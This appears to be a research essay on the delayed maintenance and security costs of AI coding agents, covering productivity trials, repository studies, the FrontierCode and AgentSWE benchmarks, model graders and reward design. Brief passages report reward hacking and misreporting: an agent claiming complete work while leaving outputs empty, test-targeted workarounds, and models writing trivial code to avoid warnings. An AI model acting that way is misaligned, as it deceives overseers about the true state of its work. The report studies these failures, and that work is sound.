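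The first trial had only 16 developers, so the true slowdown could have been from 2% to 39%, and the tools it tested are now old. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call the second trial's results an unreliable signal in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, but the plausible range was from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with a plausible range from 15% less to 9% more.

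The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR therefore thinks the measured speed-up is probably too low. Some developers also reported that the quality of their finished work, including how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, differed with and without AI. If so, the two groups of tasks left different amounts of work for later, and the time saved doesn't show the overall gain or loss.

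Self-reported speed-ups are much larger. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, whereas an 18% cut in time is a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. The two figures cover different people, tasks and tools, so the difference doesn't directly measure exaggeration. But the same respondents reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, of 1.4 to 2 times. Value may have risen less than speed partly because people use AI for jobs they wouldn't otherwise have done, such as making a polished dashboard for a project that didn't need one.

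METR checked the seven respondents who gave the highest estimates of value, which were at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see the resulting work for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

The newest experiment doesn't rely on self-reports, but its scope is narrower. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so the newer model sped up their work by about 1.8 times. The pilot had no group without AI, though, and a script's running time doesn't show whether anyone can maintain the script.

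Agents in late 2026 very probably save many developers time. The 2025 trial is still a reason for caution when estimating the costs, because developers who misjudge how long their own work takes are unlikely to notice time they have added to someone else's.

### The months after the merge

Measuring AI's effects over several months requires a guess about what would have happened without it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. The study matched projects on programming language, age and activity over the previous six months, then compared how much each group changed.

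Suppose warnings from a code-checking tool rise from 100 to 160 in the adopting projects and from 100 to 123 in the others. The estimated effect of adoption is then a 30% increase (160 ÷ 123), about what the study found.

| Monthly outcome | Change after adopting Cursor | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +2.6% | 4.4 |
| Lines of code added | +28.6% | 13.7 |
| Warnings from the checking tool | +30.3% | 6.7 |
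| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | 4.8 |
| Complexity of the code | +41.6% | 7.6 |

The changes in commits and duplication could be due to chance, but the timing is more striking. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 15% in the second, then returned to about where they would have been anyway, while the extra warnings and complexity remained.

Messier code probably did not use up the whole gain in speed. A further analysis found that projects added less code after their complexity or warnings had risen, but He and colleagues estimate that complexity would have to roughly triple, or warnings rise about fivefold, to cancel the gain, and neither came close. They suspect that many developers tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated and used it less. Lines added are also a poor measure of useful work, since a month spent simplifying a program may add very few.

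In the further analysis, project growth accounted for most of the extra warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in projects of similar size and pace. Together with the controlled comparisons of agent and human code, this suggests that much of the maintenance burden could come from how much code AI helps people add, rather than from unusually bad code.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, compared 36,855 functions and similar units that were probably AI-generated with comparable human code from the same project, written before its first known use of AI. The structural differences were tiny. In the AI code, 14% of lines were duplicates, compared with 28% in the human code, which is the opposite of what agents produced in the SlopCodeBench experiment.

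AI-assisted changes needed about as much attention as other changes in the first week, but more later. Over 30 and 90 days, developers went back to AI-assisted work more often, changed more lines, and were slightly more likely to make a change labelled as a fix. Most AI-assisted changes needed little or no such work, but a minority needed it repeatedly. A team could therefore see a harmless-looking average and still find that its next change needs repeated work.

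The comparison may exaggerate this difference. To find mature human code, Mao and colleagues took it from periods when a project's size was fairly stable. Developers revise code less in quiet periods, whoever wrote it, so some of the extra changes to AI-assisted code may have occurred because the project was busier.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual flaws through projects' histories, which neither of the two studies above did. It covered 302,579 commits by five AI tools in 6,299 projects. The researchers ran code-checking programs on each file before and after the AI's change, recorded every new problem on the lines the change had touched, and looked for the same problem in the project's latest version.

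About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, and 22.7% of the problems were still there at the end. Nearly nine in ten problems were "code smells", signs that code may be hard to maintain, such as an unused variable or a command that hides every error. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the reported problems by hand and found that about 86% were real.

Of the problems more than nine months old, 22.8% remained, compared with 21.3% of those less than three months old. If developers had steadily worked through the backlog, a smaller share of the older problems should have remained. The tools and projects changed over that time, so the comparison is rough, but it fits a pattern in which people either fix a problem soon or leave it alone, as BOBA-Bench's agents tended to do.

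Liu and colleagues had no human comparison group, so their 22.7% survival rate doesn't show that AI leaves more unrepaired problems than people do. They also counted a problem as gone if someone had deleted the whole file, which makes the rate look a little lower than it is.

### How researchers know that AI wrote the code

Code doesn't reliably show who wrote it, so each study had to look for traces of AI use that somebody had left. He et al. searched for Cursor's settings files. Liu et al. used the records attached to commits, which may include an AI tool's name or email address. Mao et al. looked for code comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and worked out which function each comment referred to.

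Each trace selects a particular kind of user. Someone who writes a settings file for Cursor may be unusually committed to it or careful about how it behaves. A programmer who credits ChatGPT in a comment may do so because they didn't fully trust the code, which would also make them more likely to change it later. All three methods miss people who paste in AI code without saying so.

Nearly half of the Cursor projects had traces of other AI tools, and the comparison projects, which didn't use Cursor, may have used them too. The study therefore measured the effect of adopting Cursor compared with ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025, which for many developers already included some AI.

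A team's reasons for adopting a tool can be a bigger problem. Suppose the invoicing company plans a major new version and buys an agent to help. Its code would have grown and become more complex that spring even without the agent. Matching on past activity can't account for a plan that nobody has started to carry out. The researchers found no sign that the two groups were diverging before adoption, which helps, but that test can't rule out a change of plans in the month of adoption.

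*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a way around the problem. The researchers will take issues that developers fixed before 2021, have agents fix the same issues, and compare the two versions of each project across its releases. The paper describes the method but has no results yet. The results will be based on code-checking tools rather than the hours people spend on repairs, and the models may have seen many of the original fixes in training.

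### When the software fails or someone attacks it

Some faults stay hidden until a program runs a rarely used part of its code. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting text from websites, the agent Devin added an argument called "cache" in a function that never defined it, so the program crashed whenever it reached that line. A maintainer removed the argument 42 days later. In librealsense, software for Intel's depth cameras, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant. A maintainer added the missing definition three weeks later.

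A security hole can be harder to notice because the program works. In one of Microsoft's open-source projects, Copilot wrote code that fetches a table from a database by inserting the table's name into a command. A test that asks for "customers" gets the customer table and passes. But the code inserts any text it receives, so an attacker who controls that text can add their own commands, perhaps to read or delete other people's data. This attack is called SQL injection. The code stayed in the project for several weeks before the maintainer rewrote it. Liu and colleagues present it as a potential hole and don't link it to a known break-in.

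The paper reports 22,687 possible security problems, in 1.7% of the AI commits. Many were coding practices that become dangerous only if later changes expose them, and some were false alarms. The paper also cites a laboratory study by Pearce and colleagues, in which about 40% of AI-generated code for security-sensitive situations had serious vulnerabilities. However, that study tested an early version of Copilot.

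AI code in real projects wasn't clearly less secure than the human code around it. Mao and colleagues ran a security checker on both and got 10.0 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.6 per 1,000 lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost identical, at just over 0.5. Results varied by language, with AI code doing worse in C and JavaScript, for example, and better in Java and Python. Because an attacker may need only one flaw, a similar rate is only partly reassuring if people produce much more code. At 0.5 high-risk alerts per 1,000 lines, every additional 10,000 lines brings about five more places to check.

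Claude's C Compiler has very good test results, but it accepts many invalid programs. Its main test suite included none, so the results did not reveal this limit. Liu and colleagues counted 3,957 commits that Claude made to the project within a few weeks. Someone who spent five minutes reading each one would need about 330 hours, or eight working weeks.

When code is invalid, a standard compiler stops and reports the line with the error. Claude's C Compiler often builds the program anyway, so the mistake may go unnoticed until the program malfunctions for a customer. Neither the programmer nor the customer helped decide which tests were enough for the compiler.

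Evidence on how often AI-written code causes serious failures in companies is much weaker, partly because companies rarely publish the causes. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covers a survey by the research firm Coleman Parkes, which found that agents had sped up writing code and moved the bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. That agrees with the evidence on review, but Undo, which sells tools for finding the causes of software faults, paid for the survey.

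### How the cost changes hands

An agent can save time overall and still leave somebody worse off. Suppose that a contributor to an open-source project uses one to write a new feature:

| Work | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor writes the change | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Maintainer reviews it | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |
| Maintainer repairs it later | 0.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Total | 5.5 hours | 4 hours |

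Total time falls by 1.5 hours, but the maintainer's work doubles from 1.5 hours to 3. If the contributor spends the three hours they saved on three more changes of the same kind, the maintainer has 12 hours of work instead of 1.5, while the contributor sees only how quickly the features were written.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes research that links AI contributions to greater pressure on reviewers and to defensive practices in open-source projects. Projects generally still allow AI help, but many now require contributors to disclose it, stay involved and take responsibility for the result. These rules shift some of the checking back to the contributors who used AI.

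In other settings, the extra work reaches other people later or not at all. In Mao and colleagues' data, it took 28 days on average before a second developer changed AI-assisted code, compared with 11 days for human code. The original author apparently did more of the early work on it, although more people eventually worked on it. Half of the projects in the Cursor study had three contributors or fewer. When one person requests, reviews and maintains the code, an agent's shortcuts mostly postpone that person's own work, which gives them a reason to care about the shortcuts.

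The people who run the software may never have seen the pull request. In December 2024, Devin wrote a web-search tool that requests a page from another server without limiting how long it waits. If the server never responds, the program can hang, and whoever is on duty has to work out why. Liu and colleagues found the code still there in 2026.

End users have the least say in the decision. They can't inspect the code, and often can't tell whether a fault came from an agent, a person or their own mistake. If an attacker used an injection vulnerability to copy the invoicing company's records, the company would pay to repair the code, but the attacker would still have its customers' names and addresses.

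### Will better agents make repair cheap?

These problems may not matter much if later models can clean up the code that earlier ones wrote. Agents already repair code, and they are getting faster and cheaper. A company might therefore see little reason to pay a programmer to tidy code today if an agent will be able to do it for a few cents next year.

For untidy code, this is a good argument. The AI commits that Liu and colleagues studied removed slightly more code smells (439,817) than they introduced (432,748). It can also make sense to wait if repairs are getting quicker. Suppose that removing the duplicated overdue rule from the invoicing program would take four hours now and two hours in a year. Waiting saves two hours, so it is worthwhile if the duplication causes less than two hours of trouble in the meantime. It caused an afternoon's worth, so the company should have fixed it at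 once. But many untidy functions cause no trouble for years, because nobody needs to change them.

The argument is weaker for mistakes and security holes. AI commits introduced more of both than they fixed, with about three new security problems for every two they removed. The count covers only the AI's own repairs, so people may have fixed some of the rest. A fault does harm until someone notices it, and then it takes work to find and fix. The fixes in Firecrawl and librealsense took about as little work as a repair can, but the faults still lasted for weeks, so making the fixes even easier would have changed almost nothing.

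Agents could also get better at finding faults, which would matter more. The reviewers in BOBA-Bench did this poorly, but the cases were hard, and later models may improve considerably. An agent that searched a project every night for undefined names and injection vulnerabilities would have caught several of the faults described here, as would the ordinary checking programs that Liu and colleagues used to find them.

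People also tend to write more software when agents are cheaper. If each repair costs half as much but a project needs three times as many, its repair bill goes up by half. The team may be happy to pay that because it also gets more features.

But different people often pay for the features and for the repairs. A volunteer maintainer may not have a budget for agents, and an agent's repair is another pull request that somebody has to check. Checking pull requests was already the bottleneck at the firms in Chen and Stratton's study.

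## How can an evaluation detect costs that arrive after the task is done?

An evaluation can measure later problems directly only by using records from after the release, and by then the team has chosen its agent and merged the code. An earlier evaluation has to look for warning signs in the submitted work, such as a missing file or a second copy of a rule. It can also simulate later work by immediately giving the agent another task on the same code.

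### What each kind of evaluation can find

| Design | Can reveal | Tends to miss | Main expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests that combine features | Errors, and features that break each other | Duplicated code, missing documentation, inputs nobody thought of | Writing the tests |
| Review by maintainers | Untidy code, poor fit with the project, some bugs | Faults that appear only when the program runs | Skilled people's time on every patch |
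| A written rubric | Specific faults, checked the same way for every agent | Anything its author left out | Writing and testing the criteria |
| Chains of tasks on the agent's own code | Regressions, and code that hinders the next change | Costs that build up over years, or that affect only human readers | Many agent runs for few independent results |
| An audit of the deliverable | Missing parts, and parts that nothing uses | Rare errors | Custom work for each product |
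| Follow-up after release | What went wrong and how long the repair took | Faults nobody has noticed yet | Months of waiting and record-keeping |

No single evaluation design would have caught every problem with the invoice export. A held-out test catches the crash only if someone thinks of exporting an empty list, just as someone had to think of combining database features for SpecBench. An audit against the original request catches the missing help page. A careful maintainer may spot the second copy of the overdue rule, but a chain of tasks exposes it only if a later request changes the rule and a hidden test then checks the exported file. Chains are easier to interpret when the agent also attempts the later tasks starting from human-written code, as in SWE-Maintain. Without that comparison, the difficulty of a later task can look like damage from earlier work.

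Code-checking tools are much cheaper to run than any of these methods, but different tools can rank the same code differently. *SWE-CI* (2026), a benchmark for maintaining projects over time, compared models' successful solutions with the human ones. The models did better on Pylint, which checks conventions such as line length and naming, but worse on the maintainability index, a formula that includes complexity. There is also reason to doubt the index. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, describes an experiment in which the index and cyclomatic complexity moved in opposite directions. In another, covering 787,562 pairs of human and AI functions, complexity measures added little information once the researchers controlled for code size.

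### FrontierCode: a maintainer's judgement as a benchmark

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode on 8 June 2026 to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's work. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. The task descriptions are about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, so the agent has to infer some of what the maintainer wants from the project itself.

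The maintainer writes a list of criteria for each task and marks some as blockers, meaning faults that would stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch scores the weighted share of all criteria that it meets. For example, if the non-blocking criteria carry 30% of the total weight, a patch that passes every blocker and meets half of the non-blocking criteria by weight scores 85%.

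Ordinary hidden tests and the project's own build and formatting checks cover some of the criteria. Four other methods reach faults that those checks miss, or avoid rejecting good work:

- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail.
- Scope limits control which files the agent may edit and how many lines it may change. A language model can also check that an edit stays within, for example, a single function.
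- A language model adapts the hidden tests, or sometimes the application code, to details such as the agent's choice of function names. The tests then run as usual.
- A language model reads the patch and scores it against a written question about, say, readability. The patch passes if the score reaches a threshold.

The first of these would have caught the tests in *Merged, Not Measured* that also passed on the old code and so couldn't show any improvement. But weak tests can pass this check too. The agent's two tests of the invoice export would fail on the old program, which had no export, but they wouldn't cover an empty list. Adapting the tests solves the problem of strict tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench, though a model allowed to edit the application code could also remove a real fault.

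Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution and then checks that a valid but unusual one doesn't fail. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to see whether the scores separate them.

### Two patches that behave the same today

One task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project. Different parts of the program printed their own warnings. The agent had to create one function, LOG_WARNING, that adds the "warning:" prefix and sends the message to standard error, the channel for errors and warnings. It then had to use the function for every warning in the project.

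The maintainer wanted multi-line warnings to go entirely through LOG_WARNING, but Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and wrote the rest directly to standard error.

| | Maintainer's version | Opus 4.8's version |
|---|---|---|
| Today | The whole warning goes to standard error | The whole warning goes to standard error |
| If LOG_WARNING later writes to a file instead | The whole warning goes to the file | The first line goes to the file and the rest to standard error |

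The two produce identical output today, so no test of the program's current behaviour can distinguish them. The fault resembles the invoicing program's second overdue rule because a programmer who later changes the function will reasonably but wrongly assume that the change applies to every warning. FrontierCode makes this fault a blocker, so the patch scores zero even though it works.

A score of zero accurately records that this maintainer would have refused the patch on the first attempt, but it greatly overstates the expected harm from this mistake. The request to encapsulate all warning logs supports the maintainer's reading, but neither the request nor the project guidelines supplied with it mention multi-line warnings. The fault does no harm unless somebody changes LOG_WARNING, and in an ordinary review the maintainer could get it fixed with one comment. Another maintainer might have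 merged the patch and tidied it later.

### FrontierCode's scores, then and now

At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best scores, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. On those 50, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. Each score is the average of five runs at the model's best reasoning setting.

Cognition has changed the benchmark twice since. In version 1.1, a run scores zero if the agent consulted an online source that contained the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, introduced larger tasks from 55% more projects, with 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug in a second place that the request didn't mention.

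| Model | Version 1.1, hardest 100 tasks | Version 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |
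| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 points |

The models' scores are much further apart on the new version. The scores fell because the benchmark became harder, so comparing 45.5% with the launch scores doesn't measure progress since June.

In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opened with the 50.0% that SWE-2 scored on FrontierCode 1.1, so the company was advertising its own model with a score from its own benchmark. Cognition also keeps the tasks private, which stops other companies from training on them but also stops outsiders from checking whether the criteria are fair. The headline claim about accuracy is hard to assess because the tasks are private. Lu and colleagues also state it differently in two places, reporting an 81% lower rate of false passes than SWE-Bench Pro in one and 81% fewer grading errors of both kinds than other leading benchmarks in the other.

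The benefit of Cognition's training carried over to the new version of FrontierCode, even though SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. Cognition built SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, which fell by a similar amount. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on the new version, so its fall isn't good evidence that Cognition had tuned it to version 1.1. The two versions share a method, and possibly some tasks, so this doesn't rule out an advantage on FrontierCode in general.

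### Judging a product by using it

AgentSWE, the October 2026 benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other AI agents, takes almost the opposite approach. Wang and colleagues grade what the finished product does for its user, not the quality of its code. When the job is to build or extend a product, the coding agent gets a written requirement and two sample cases. It can submit versions and get feedback on how they handle the samples. The evaluators then freeze the product and run it on six new cases, which test things the requirement asks for but the samples leave out. A product that doesn't start, takes too long or produces no usable output scores zero on that case. Otherwise, a language model grades the result against a rubric based on the requirement.

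The main comparison covered five models, and none came close to delivering what the requirements asked for:

| Work | Tasks | Best model's average |
|---|---|---|
| Build a new agent | 10 | 19.1 out of 100 |
| Add features to an existing agent | 10 | 31.6 out of 100 |
| Improve a working agent's score | 5 | 4.7% of the possible improvement |

In the last row, an agent that raised a score from 40 to 43 would have gained 3 of the 60 remaining points, or 5% of the possible improvement.

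Many of the newly built products looked finished but didn't work. In 157 of 270 runs on new cases (58%), the product failed an automatic check, nearly always by crashing or running out of time. Reading the code was no substitute for running it. Leaving out the weakest model, a language model that reviewed the source code gave almost the same average score to products that earned nothing (44.2) as to those that earned something (45.8). Automatic checks can also miss failures. One extension to OpenWiki, a documentation tool, passed every check and reported its work complete, but left four of its five required kinds of output empty on every new case.

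AgentSWE can't detect duplicated rules or confusing functions, because an untidy product that works gets full marks. It also measures the product soon after delivery, without asking anyone to extend it. The scores are noisy too. GPT-5.6 Sol built one product three times under the same conditions and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. On one task, GPT-5.5 scored 21.8 in OpenAI's Codex harness and 42.8 in another harness, so a team should test the model and harness it will use.

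### How reliable are model graders?

Both benchmarks rely partly on language models as graders. In BOBA-Bench, model reviewers did little better than guessing at telling broken code from working code. They seem to do much better when asked a narrow question.

*ProjDevBench* (2026) used a model to judge whether each submission broke an explicit rule of the task. Its verdicts matched those of human experts 85% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). In *SWE Atlas* (2026), three models applied 1,306 small, self-contained criteria to the same answers, and the kappa between each pair was about 0.74 to 0.84. When one model graded the same 30 answers five times, the kappa between its verdicts was 0.98. The grading is therefore repeatable, but a model can make the same mistake each time, and other models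 can make it too.

Models agree less with people on open questions. In *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026), models counted the faults in 100 patches under 18 headings, and the correlation between their counts and those of two experienced developers ranged from 0.395 to 0.684. Kadam cites a study in which models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. In another study, every model grader's scores changed after superficial edits such as renamed variables or extra comments.

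The direction of the errors also varies. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model tested in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), rejected between 22.5% and 39.6% of correct programs, whereas most reviewers in BOBA-Bench accepted too much. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) describes a cautious grader. On 292 solutions that people had labelled, every solution it accepted was good, but it accepted only 64.6% of the good ones. Yet it also accepted four out of five solutions that weren't valid Java, which a compiler would have rejected.

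Small grading errors add up when failing any one blocker gives a patch a score of zero. Suppose a task has ten blockers, and each wrongly fails a good patch 2% of the time, independently of the others. About 18% of good patches would then score zero (1 − 0.98¹⁰). With 14 blockers, about 25% would. It therefore makes sense to use ordinary tests for blockers where possible, as FrontierCode's designers prefer, and to leave most questions of style to the non-blocking criteria.

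### Long chains and small samples

Chains of tasks avoid questions of taste, because they test whether the next change works. But 20 requests in one chain provide much less information than 20 separate tasks, since one early mistake can affect all the rest. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent results is

total requests / (1 + (requests per chain − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between results in the same chain. If r is 0.2, then 200 requests in 50 chains of four are worth about 125 independent results, while the same 200 requests in 10 chains of 20 are worth about 42. Longer chains can reveal slower damage, but an evaluator needs more of them to tell two agents apart.

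### What happens when quality becomes the reward

Training that rewards only passing tests gives a tidy patch and a clumsy one the same reward if both pass. If this is why agents neglect quality, developers could reward quality as well.

*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that researchers at Xiaomi and three universities used in training their MiMo models. The grader is itself a coding agent. It compares all the model's attempts at the same task and ranks those that pass the tests. The ranking uses five criteria, including whether the patch changes only what it needs to and follows the project's conventions. Training then moves some of the credit from the worse passing attempts to the better ones.

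For example, if three of six attempts pass, each passing attempt normally gets a weight of +0.5 and each failing one −0.5. Suppose the grader rates two of the passing attempts as strong but finds a workaround written for the tests in the third. With the study's settings, their weights become 0.71, 0.64 and 0.14, which still add up to about 1.5. The third attempt still counts as a success, but it has much less effect on the model's training.

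Training with the grader also improved the test results. After 28 rounds, the model passed 62.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, compared with 50.2% for a model trained on tests alone. However, the second model had passed 58.5% at round 20 before getting worse. The gain over that earlier result is 3.7 points rather than 12.

The evidence on quality is weaker. Claude Opus 5 compared the two models' work on 30 tasks, with the models' identities hidden, and gave average scores of 4.03 and 3.70 out of 5. The training used a different model as its grader, but the five criteria were the same. No maintainer reviewed the patches and nobody built on them, so the training may have produced better code or just code that model graders score highly.

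Kadam found this kind of gap in experiments with four models. In one method, a model repeatedly revised its code to remove warnings from a code-checking tool. A second method used the same number of attempts and kept the version that ranked best, partly by the tool's warnings. Revising the code produced fewer warnings, but an independent model grader rated the revised code lower for all four models. With two of the models, the code selected by the second method passed fewer hidden tests as the number of attempts grew. Kadam's review also describes models that learned to write trivial code because it gets few warnings.

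*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) advises using such preferences for secondary goals and granting the reward only when the code runs correctly. Xiaomi's method does this by letting only passing attempts earn credit for quality. This prevents a model from scoring well with tidy code that fails its tests, but a passing patch may still be tidy only in ways the grader notices.

None of this yet rewards an agent for what happens after the task. SWE-2's training reward was 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus a penalty for the cost of running the model, and it didn't account for later repairs. A developer could instead reward an agent when the next change to its code succeeds, but each reward would then require at least one more attempt at a task, and the agent might learn to prepare only for the kinds of change that training includes. User feedback is another possible source of rewards,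 but *The Verification Horizon* (2026), an account of designing rewards for coding agents, notes that developers still mostly extract it from old logs for a later round of training.

### A plan for choosing an agent

A team that wants to choose an agent should test it on the team's own code. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional article about the code editor Cursor, describes an engineer there who found that public scores no longer matched how developers received new models, so his team built its own evaluation. A smaller company can do a simple version. Suppose the invoicing company is choosing between agents A and B:

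1. Choose 40 past changes to the program: 10 separate ones and 10 chains of three related ones. The code is private, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers. Write each request as the team normally would.
2. Let the agents run the existing tests and a few examples of the new behaviour. Hold back tests that combine features, try unusual inputs such as an empty list, and repeat the checks for earlier requests in the chain.
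3. Have each agent attempt everything three times, and average the results instead of keeping the best. In the chains, let the agent continue from its own code, and also have it attempt the later requests from the team's code. If the team would normally report a failed test to the agent, do so here too, since outside feedback helped in BOBA-Bench.
4. Use each product as a customer would, and compare it with the request item by item. Check that the new code is actually in use.
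5. For each agent, pick 30 tasks at random from those it passed and give one patch from each to the programmers who would have to maintain it. Mix in some human patches, hide who wrote what, and record the minutes spent on each review.

Thirty patches per agent can reveal only large differences between agents. If the programmers would accept about 60% of each agent's patches, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points for each agent's acceptance rate and 25 for the difference between the two rates.

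A model grader can extend the review to more patches if the company first checks it against the programmers' verdicts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends simple pass-or-fail questions and separate figures for the two kinds of error, which the company can then correct for:

actual rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the grader flags 70% of the patches with real problems and 10% of the sound ones, and it flags 34% of a new batch, then about 40% of that batch has problems, since (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.40. But the flags don't reliably show which patches those are.

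The company should test again whenever the model, the harness or its standing instructions change, and perhaps every three months otherwise. A task is no longer a fair test once someone has used it to improve the instructions, so the company should keep some tasks sealed and replace the others with recent work. It should also label each merged change with the agent that wrote it and check for repairs to that change after 7, 30 and 90 days. In Mao and colleagues' data, the extra work on AI-assisted code showed up only after the first week.

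Evaluators can use those records to include repairs in the price. The table gives a hypothetical example with 20 accepted features from each agent and programmers' time at $80 an hour.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent fees, including failed attempts | $100 | $400 |
| Writing requests and reviewing | 20 hours, $1,600 | 24 hours, $1,920 |
| Price per feature at the merge | $85 | $116 |
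| Repairs within 90 days | 25 hours, $2,000 | 6 hours, $480 |
| Price per feature after 90 days | $185 | $140 |

Agent A looks about a quarter cheaper on the day of the merge, but it is about a third more expensive once repairs are included. It would be cheaper overall only if its repairs took less than about 14 hours.

The company needs a rule for what counts as a repair. When it changed the overdue period from 30 days to 14, the change itself was new work, but the afternoon spent finding the forgotten second copy should be added to the total time spent on the export. So should the time support staff spend on complaints.

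This calculation can't account for rare disasters. Even if none of 20 features turns out to have a serious security hole, the true rate could be as high as one in seven. The company should have a person read every change to the code that handles payments, logins and customers' records, whichever agent it buys.
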